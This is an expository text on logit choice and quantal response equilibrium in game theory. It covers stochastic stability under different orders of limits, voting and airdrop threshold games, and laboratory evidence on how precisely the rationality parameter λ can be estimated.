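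In a coordination game, a tie cannot hold the population in place. Among 100 people with γ = 2, a person is indifferent when 66 of the other 99 are activating. When 66 people are activating, the other 34 are indifferent, but each activator sees only 65 others activating and wants to stop. Sandholm and Staudigl (2014), in *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I*, prove that for any number of actions, no mixed state is an equilibrium when people meet at random, never meet themselves and take their own move into account. The only effect of the tie-breaking convention is to shift the population's tipping point by about one person.

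### Taking λ first or N first

We can reach the limit of a large population of exact maximisers by letting either λ or N go to infinity first. If λ goes first, with N fixed, behaviour depends mainly on how rare mistakes are, whereas if N goes first, with λ fixed, it depends mainly on averaging over many independent choices.

In the entry game, the share of people in the market tends to 0.7 whichever limit is taken first. With 1,000 people who allow for their own entry, 699 or 700 are in the market in the limit as λ goes to infinity. If N goes to infinity first, with λ = 100, the share concentrates on the logit equilibrium of 0.692, which rises to 0.7 as λ grows. At N = 1,000 and λ = 100, about 691 people are in the market, with a standard deviation of about 3.

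Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, proves that this agreement is general for two actions. Let the shortfall of a share be the highest value of U minus its value there. Under logit choice, the time spent near a share is approximately

exp(−λN × shortfall),

whichever limit comes first, and also when λ and N grow together at any relative speed. The theorem requires payoffs to settle down to a fixed function of the share as N grows. It does not depend on how people break ties.

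The proof divides the logarithm of the long-run formula by λN. The payoff term becomes an average of payoff gaps, which approaches U whichever limit is taken first. The counting term is at most 0.69/λ for every N, so it vanishes as λ grows.

The theorem also covers noise other than logit, but the potential U then changes. Under logit choice, the probability of a mistake that loses d falls like exp(−λd). Under normal shocks with variance 1/λ, it falls like exp(−λd²/4). Under a fixed error rate of exp(−λ), it doesn't depend on d. In each case, U is the sum of the coefficient of −λ in the exponent (d, d²/4 or 1) over the shares where activating is better, minus its sum over the shares where activating is worse.

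These potentials can have different highest peaks. In a variant of the stag hunt, a hare is still worth 2 but a stag is worth sx² when a share x hunts stags. Sandholm's formulas give the value of s above which the long run favours stags:

| Noise | Stags win when s is above |
|---|---|
| Fixed error rate | 8 |
| Logit | 6 |
| Normal shocks | 5.37 |

Raising s widens the range of shares where stags are better and increases the advantage within that range even more. The probability of a mistake depends most strongly on the size of the advantage under normal shocks, and not at all under a fixed error rate.

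For s between 6 and 8, the same logit rule selects different conventions depending on the procedure. The principal branch, which follows an equilibrium as λ grows, leads to everyone hunting hares, because stags are worth s/4 at an even split, which is less than 2. The long-run distribution of a finite population settles on stags, because it depends on how hard it is to leave each convention.

When the gap is a straight line, as in games of random pairing, the three kinds of noise and every other rule that Sandholm's theorem covers select the risk-dominant action. For curved gaps, Sandholm shows that an action is selected under every such rule if and only if, for every size of advantage, it is ahead by more than that amount over at least as wide a range of shares as its rival.

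### Three or more actions

With two actions, the population moves along a line and must retrace its path to return, so crossings in the two directions balance. With three actions, it can leave a convention by one route and come back by another. There is then generally no simple formula for long-run behavior, and finding the stable state requires finding the most likely sequence of mistakes between every pair of conventions.

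Sandholm and Staudigl solve this problem for the case where λ goes to infinity first. They say it is an open question whether the two orders of limits agree when there are more than two actions. Sandholm and Staudigl (2018), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, begin to analyze the case where N goes to infinity first and leave the comparison to later work. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, also takes λ to infinity first, but studies two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, with two actions each.

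Potential games with logit choice are an exception because the formula still holds for them. The count becomes the number of ways to divide N people among all the actions, and its contribution still shrinks like 1/λ. In the routing game with two pairs of identical roads, the count also determines which of the tied equilibria the drivers use. With eight drivers and λ going to infinity, every assignment that puts four drivers on each road is equally likely. Of these 4,900 assignments, 2,520 put exactly two drivers on each route. As the number of drivers grows, the routes' shares concentrate on a quarter each, as in the continuous model.

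### Imitation

When people copy others, the two orders of limits can give different answers, even with two actions. Sandholm's survey gives an example based on work by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson. The gap is 2 − 3x, so the game resembles the entry game and its only equilibrium is at 2/3. A person who revises picks someone at random and copies them with probability proportional to that person's payoff. Occasionally the reviser mutates, switching actions for no reason.

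If the population grows first and mutations then become rare, the long-run share is 2/3. If mutations become rare first, everyone ends up choosing the same action. Copying then changes nothing, and only a mutation can restart the process. With 100 people, the population spends 4.6 percent of its time with everybody activating at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, and 83 percent at a rate of 10⁻⁷.

Sandholm (2012), in *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, shows that adding at least one person for each action who never abandons it removes the conflict, because there is then always someone to copy. Both orders then give the result that the original model gave when the population limit was taken first. Logit choosers don't need these committed people because they can take up an action that nobody is using.

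### Voting, where the gap shrinks as the population grows

Sandholm's theorem compares populations of different sizes that face nearly the same payoff gap at each share. In an election, the gap depends on population size because a single vote matters less in a larger electorate.

Suppose each of N citizens is equally likely to favour either of two candidates. Voting costs c, and having the preferred candidate win is worth B. A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied or the citizen's candidate is one vote behind. In both cases it raises the chance of winning by one half, since a coin toss settles a tied election. If q is the probability of such a close result, the gap in favour of voting is

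qB/2 − c.

When M other people vote, q is about √(2/(πM)). If a fixed share of citizens votes, M grows with N, so q goes to zero and the gap approaches −c. At a fixed λ, turnout therefore tends to

1 / (1 + exp(λc)).

Exact maximisers vote only until q falls to 2c/B. With B = 10 and c = 1, this happens when about 16 people vote, however large the electorate is.

| λ | Turnout among 1,000 | Turnout among 1,000,000 | Limit as N grows |
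|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 27.0% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 0.83% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.037% | 0.0045% |
| Infinite | 1.6% | 0.0016% | 0 |

The turnout rate goes to zero whether λ or N goes to infinity first, but the number of voters depends on the order. If λ goes first, about 16 people vote, however large the country is. If N goes first, the number of voters grows without bound at every λ, and nearly all of them vote by mistake.

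When voting costs nothing, turnout itself depends on the order of limits. The payoff gain from voting is positive at every N, so exact maximisers all vote. But the gain shrinks to zero as N grows, so at any fixed λ turnout tends to one half. With a million citizens and λ = 10, it is 51 percent. If λ grows in proportion to √N, turnout can tend to any value between one half and 100 percent, such as 70 percent when λ is about 0.18√N. In the limit of large N, voting and abstaining tie exactly at every level of turnout, so the potential is flat and Sandholm's theorem does not determine which level results.

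### How large λ must be for everyone to coordinate

A theorem about infinite λ says little about a particular group unless we know how large a λ is large enough. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, give a bound for people on a network in which everyone has K neighbours. An activating person gets 1 − θ from each neighbour who activates and −θ from each who does not, and θ is below one half, so activating is risk-dominant. They show that the long-run probability that all N people activate is at least

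(1 / (1 + exp(−λK(1/2 − θ))))^N.

This is the probability that N independent logit choosers would all choose the better action if each faced a payoff gap of K(1/2 − θ). With 14 people and θ = 0.3, a λ of about 14 is enough for a 95 percent chance of full coordination when everyone has two neighbours. About 7 is enough with four neighbours, and about 2.2 when everyone is linked to everyone else.

Wang and colleagues conclude that better-connected people do not need to be as rational, and that the necessary λ is inversely proportional to K. They prove this proportionality only for the bound, not for the necessary λ itself. Much of the effect comes from summing payoffs over neighbours, which makes payoff differences larger for people with more neighbours. If each person earned the average over neighbours, the bound would be 28 for every K.

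The bound rises slowly with group size. With averaged payoffs, it is 49 for 1,000 people and 84 for a million. At any fixed λ, though, the chance that everyone activates goes to zero as N grows. With λ = 10 and averaged payoffs, a person surrounded by activators errs about once in 1,100 choices, so about 91 people in a population of 100,000 are making a mistake at any moment. The definition of stochastic stability for large populations therefore refers to time spent near a state instead of exactly at it.

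### Rewards that arrive only above a threshold

People who launch a new blockchain often give potential users free tokens, called an airdrop. The tokens have value only if enough recipients then do some work for the system. Georganas, Kiayias and Penna (2025), in *Airdrop Games*, study this as a game with a threshold. If at least τ of n people contribute, everyone gets a reward R, including those who did nothing. Each contributor bears a cost α.

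Nobody contributing is an equilibrium whenever τ is above 1. Exactly τ people contributing is also an equilibrium if R is at least α, because the group would fail if any of them stopped. The potential is zero when nobody contributes and R − ατ when exactly τ people do. As λ goes to infinity, the group therefore succeeds if R > ατ and fails if R < ατ. In one of their examples, ten people each pay 1 to contribute and five contributors are enough. Success is an equilibrium at any reward of 1 or more, but it is the long-run outcome in this limit only when the reward is above 5.

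At exactly 5, the potentials tie and the count decides. There are 252 ways to choose the five contributors and only one way for nobody to contribute, so the group succeeds with probability 252/253. (Georganas and colleagues print 1/253 for this case, which is the probability of failure under their own theorem.)

The count also matters at finite λ. With a reward of 4, the group fails in the limit, but the long-run formula gives success 86 percent of the time at λ = 1 and 1.1 percent at λ = 10. Less careful people do better here because enough of them contribute by mistake to reach the threshold.

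A reward above 5 makes success likely in the long run, but it doesn't make the group succeed sooner. Until four others have contributed, the next contributor pays 1 and gets nothing, whatever the reward. Below the threshold, the number of contributors hovers around n/(1 + exp(λα)), which has the same form as turnout in a large election. Georganas and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, at λ = 10, a group with no contributors would need more than 10¹⁶ individual revisions, on average, to reach five. Lowering the cost of contributing shortens the wait, so they recommend recruiting people who already run similar software for another blockchain.

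## What experiments show about the rationality parameter

In laboratory games, people choose the better-paying action more often than the worse one, and their mistakes usually become rarer with practice. A logit rule whose λ rises with practice fits both facts. Other results fit it less well. Higher stakes do not reliably make people more accurate, some people repeat the same mistake round after round, and the λ that fits one game often does not fit another.

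### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

In 1995 Jack Ochs published an experiment on a game whose only Nash equilibrium leaves each player with a tie between two actions. The matcher wins if both players choose the same action, and the mismatcher wins if they choose differently. Matching on the first action paid the matcher four times as much as matching on the second, while the mismatcher's prize was always the same.

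The matcher is indifferent only if the mismatcher chooses the first action 20 percent of the time, and the mismatcher is indifferent only if the matcher chooses each action half the time. The larger prize therefore has no effect on the matcher's own choices in Nash equilibrium. Logit matchers, however, favour the action with the larger prize.

In their 1995 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted a logit equilibrium to each block of rounds, using the same λ for both roles. Turocy (2016) repeated the calculation in *Doing statistical game theory* and got the same values. Payoffs are in 1982 US cents, and the matcher's larger prize was worth 1.1 cents.

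| Rounds | Matchers choosing the first action | Mismatchers choosing the first action | Fitted λ | Logit equilibrium at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6%, 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0%, 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4%, 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | Infinite | 50%, 20% |

In the first 32 rounds, Nash equilibrium fits worse than assuming that everyone tossed a fair coin, because mismatchers chose the first action almost twice as often as Nash equilibrium predicts. In rounds 33 to 48, Nash equilibrium fits better than coin tossing, but logit equilibrium fits better than both and matches each role's behaviour to within half a percentage point.

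Players in the last row were not perfectly rational, even though the estimate is infinite. Against the mismatchers' actual play in those four rounds, the first action earned matchers 0.32 cents on average and the second 0.20, yet most matchers chose the second. Most mismatchers also chose their lower-paying action. The estimate is infinite because matchers choose the first action at least half the time in every logit equilibrium, and the Nash end of the curve lies closest to the data. Chance may explain why matchers chose the first action only 45.5 percent of the time, since the block is short and that share is only about two standard errors below one half.

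Turocy calculated a log-likelihood of −2796 for the first block, but the published value is −1747. The two figures agree almost exactly if the block contained 1,280 choices per role instead of the 2,048 that Turocy assumed. The fitted λ is the same either way, but a smaller sample makes the odd result in the last block easier to attribute to chance.

### How precisely can λ be measured?

There are two common ways to estimate λ. The equilibrium method computes the logit equilibrium at each λ and picks the λ whose equilibrium is closest to the data. The payoff method calculates what each action would have earned against the other players' observed choices, then fits a logit curve that predicts choices from those payoffs. The payoff method is much faster in large games because it doesn't require solving for an equilibrium.

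They can disagree completely. For Ochs's last four rounds, the equilibrium method gives an infinite λ and the payoff method gives zero.

Turocy also simulated players who followed a logit equilibrium of Ochs's game with λ = 1.5. In each of 100 simulations, a pair played 50 rounds. The equilibrium method was right on average, but individual estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half of them fell between 1.05 and 1.88. The payoff method gave a lower value in 86 of the 100 simulations and averaged 1.35.

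Bland and Turocy (2025) compare the two methods in more detail in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*. In *Application*, a worked example of this kind of estimation, Bland concludes that the payoff method can be unreliable because the curve it fits may be far from the curve of actual equilibria.

Estimating λ is also harder in coordination games, because they can have several logit equilibria at the same λ. For example, in the stag hunt where a hare is worth 3 and a successful stag hunt 4, suppose 97 percent of a group hunts stags. On the principal branch the best-fitting λ is zero, because no equilibrium on that branch has more than half the group hunting stags. On the other branch the fitted λ is about 3.9. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, proposes a simulation method that can estimate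 λ when there is more than one equilibrium.

### Can quantal response equilibrium fit any data?

Logit equilibrium often fits experimental data well. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, examined how much that tells us. They proved that a researcher who can freely choose the distribution of the payoff shocks can find a quantal response equilibrium that matches any pattern of choices in any finite game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. This remains true if the shocks must be independent of one another or must all have the same distribution, but not if the researcher imposes both conditions.

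The entry game, with its payoff gap of 0.7 − x, is a simple example. Suppose 90 percent of people enter, so that entering pays 0.2 less than staying out. Staying out has no payoff shock, and the shock to entering is +0.4 with probability 0.9 and −3.6 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Entering then looks better 90 percent of the time, so 90 percent enter, and this share is an equilibrium. Other mean-zero shocks can produce any other share in the same way.

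Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game is uninformative unless the researcher restricts the shocks beforehand, but they do not reject the theory.

Goeree and colleagues replied to an early draft with their conditions on choice probabilities, which make the better action the more likely choice and a tie an even split. Independent shocks with identical distributions meet these conditions, and Goeree and colleagues note that nearly all applied work assumes such shocks. The conditions look technical, but they rule out most outcomes:

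- In the entry game, no share above 0.7 is possible, because more than half the population would be choosing the worse action. No share of one half or less is possible either, because entering is better there. The tie at 0.7 would require a share of one half. Only shares strictly between 0.5 and 0.7 remain.
- In Ochs's game, matchers must choose the first action more than half the time and mismatchers between 20 and 50 percent of the time. That is 15 percent of all possible outcomes. The first three blocks of data fall inside this region and the last block falls outside.

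The conditions also imply that raising a player's prize for one action makes that player choose it more often in games like Ochs's. Nash equilibrium implies no change, but several laboratory experiments have found an increase.

This answers the objection that the theory excludes nothing, but it does not settle whether the shocks are independent and identically distributed. Goeree and colleagues show that the theory can make implausible predictions when some payoffs are much noisier than others. If three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and independent normal shocks have variances of 100, 10 and 0.01, the theory predicts that people choose the worst option about half the time. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence of such behaviour.

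Even with logit shocks, one treatment of a simple game is a weak test of the theory. Every share between 0.5 and 0.7 in the entry game is a logit equilibrium at exactly one λ, so any observed share in that range fits perfectly. A second treatment makes it possible to reject the theory. If 64.2 percent enter in the first treatment, λ is 10. With the same λ and the threshold raised to 0.9, the theory predicts that 77.6 percent will enter in the second. Haile and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, in which the payoffs change but the distribution of the shocks does not. With two actions, the probability of activating then cannot fall as the payoff gap rises, whatever that distribution is.

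### Entry experiments

James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale published the best-known experiments on entry games in 1995. In each round they announced a market's capacity to a group of 20 people. Entering paid more than staying out when the number of entrants was below capacity and less when it was above. The number of entrants followed the capacity closely, even though the players could not talk to each other.

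Where entry missed the tie, it tended to be too high at small capacities and too low at large ones. A logit rule produces the same pattern because it pulls the share of entrants towards one half. However, the 20 players differed widely in how often they entered and at which capacities, as one would expect if each had a personal threshold rather than all randomising with the same probability. Total entry can therefore be close to the tie even though hardly any individual appears to randomise.

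### Coordination in groups of 20

Repeated coordination games show mistakes more directly, because the experimenter can compare each choice with the best response to the previous round. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran 12 sessions in Hong Kong, each with 20 students who played 200 rounds. Every student chose between actions a and b and wanted to match as many others as possible, but one group preferred matching on a and the other preferred matching on b.

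In the first of the three versions, the payoff gap in favour of a was x − 0.43 for the 11 members of group A and x − 0.67 for the 9 members of group B, where x is the share of the other 19 players who choose a. The three equilibria are everyone choosing a, everyone choosing b, and each group choosing its own favourite. No tie was possible, because neither 0.43 × 19 nor 0.67 × 19 is a whole number.

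More than 92 percent of choices in every session were best responses to the previous round. The rate of other choices, which Lim and Neary call deviations, fell over the rounds, so behaviour moved towards the threshold rule with experience.

The remaining deviations were nothing like independent logit errors:

- **They came in runs.** In the first version, people who had just deviated did so again 53 percent of the time. People who had just chosen a best response deviated 3 percent of the time.
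- **They leaned towards the favourite action.** When a was the best response, 2.25 percent of group A's choices and 20.85 percent of group B's were deviations.
- **They did not depend on payoffs in the way the logit rule requires.** Deviations should become rarer when the best response pays more and commoner when the alternative pays more. No single session showed both effects.

Payoffs can explain part of the second result. When everyone else chooses a, deviating lowers the payoff of a group A member by 0.57 and that of a group B member by only 0.33. A logit rule with λ = 6.6 matches group A's deviation rate of 2.25 percent and implies a rate of about 10 percent for group B, half the observed rate. This calculation is rough because the groups were not always at full agreement.

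The test behind the third result is weaker than it looks because the number of others choosing action a determines both payoffs. Within a group, as long as the same action stays best, a rise in one payoff always comes with a proportional fall in the other. The regression can therefore separate their effects only by comparing the two groups or by comparing rounds in which different actions were best.

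Some students said in exit surveys that they had deviated on purpose to show that they disliked the current convention. That explains the runs, and it means a fitted λ would partly measure protest instead of imprecision.

In every session, play left at least one equilibrium. It moved between the regions of attraction of the three equilibria 5 to 27 times per session. The waits between moves were far shorter than in the stag hunts of the previous section, partly because the groups were small and everyone chose at once. In the first version, when 11 people choose a and 9 choose b, three deviations in the same direction are enough to change which equilibrium best responses lead to.

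*A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) examined coordination on networks and found more support for logit choice. In its data, 96 percent of decisions were best responses to the previous round, and deviations were rarer when they cost more. Mäs and Nax also found differences between individuals. According to *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017), deviations were also rarer when the best response was the action a subject preferred, so Mäs and Nax agree with Lim and Neary that deviations have a direction. Lim and Neary consider their own test of payoffs more thorough, because each of their versions had 80 different payoff levels, while half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had six.

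High rates of best response do not appear in every experiment. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, found that their subjects did not simply respond to the last round. Simulations using the rule that subjects had followed matched the laboratory results. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports that experienced players settled on the equilibrium that gave everyone the highest payoff, rather than the risk-dominant one, which logit noise favours in the long run. An experiment of a few hundred rounds can't refute a claim about the long run, but the players' reactions to deviations did not suggest that noise was pushing them toward the risk-dominant equilibrium.

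### Higher stakes

Raising the stakes often does not make choices as accurate as a fixed λ predicts. Goeree and colleagues cite work by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices stayed just as variable when stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. A rule based on the ratio of payoffs fitted those data better.

Stakes affect behaviour in some games. In ordinary centipede experiments, fewer than 10 percent of players stopped at the first chance, although that is the only equilibrium outcome. When the pot could reach thousands of dollars, people stopped earlier, though most still did not stop at the first chance.

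Haile and colleagues collect similar evidence that one distribution of shocks seldom fits several treatments. In one set of auctions, a formal test rejected a fixed distribution. In other studies, the best-fitting noise changed with the size of the payoffs or the players' experience. In the traveller's dilemma, however, a pricing game in which the lower claim earns a bonus, a single λ accounted for the effect of changing that bonus.

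### Which values of λ can be compared

Comparing λ across games requires payoffs in the same currency because λ has units, but a common currency doesn't settle which players were more precise. Turocy lists McKelvey and Palfrey's approximate estimates for two other games, one from Barry O'Neill and one from Rapoport and Richard Boebel, in the same 1982 cents as Ochs's game. Multiplying λ by the difference between a game's best and worst payoffs gives a number without units.

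| Game | λ per cent | Spread of payoffs, in cents | λ × spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, rounds 1–16 | 1.85 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| O'Neill, four actions | 1.3 | 9.1 | 12 |
| Rapoport and Boebel, five actions | 0.25 | 11.4 | 2.9 |

Ochs's players have the highest λ when payoffs are measured in cents and the lowest λ relative to the stakes. The first column suits people whose errors are a fixed number of cents, and the last suits people whose errors grow in proportion to the payoffs, so neither is right in general. An estimate is even less useful without its payoff scale. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021), a λ of 1.05 best fits a set of two-action games by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, but we can't tell from that number whether their players were more careful than Ochs's.

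Differences between people make comparison harder still, since a single λ fitted to a mixed group changes with the stakes even if nobody's λ does. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) fitted models in which players have different λs and, in one version, underestimate everyone else's. They found significant differences between players, and in some games players underestimated each other's λ. In most of the games, however, the models fitted about equally well.

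An apparently low λ can therefore come from a wrong belief. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) compares a logit model in which players predict each other correctly with one in which they think others reason less far ahead than they do. The second fits better in games where the pot grows linearly. Adding logit noise to the model of limited reasoning improves its fit in every class of game studied, so neither mistaken beliefs nor noisy choice alone is enough to explain play.

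A λ estimated in one game sometimes carries over to another. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (Madadi Asl and Sadeghi, 2025) uses a related model to estimate how noisy people's choices were when they divided 100 points, worth one euro, with someone who had to accept. This estimate predicted offers well in the ultimatum game, where the other person can refuse and leave both with nothing, and an estimate from the ultimatum game also predicted the first game's divisions well. But someone who gives away half the money when nobody can object is probably being fair, not making a mistake, and a taste for fairness would carry over between the two games just as well as a λ.

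The closest comparisons keep the game, the payoffs and the type of player the same and change one thing, such as experience. Even then, the other games people play can matter. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) varied the range from which they drew the payoffs of a series of coordination games. People coordinated more often when the range was narrower, as they would if they spread a limited ability to tell payoffs apart over the range they expected. On this account, the same person facing the same payoffs can have a different λ depending on which games came before.
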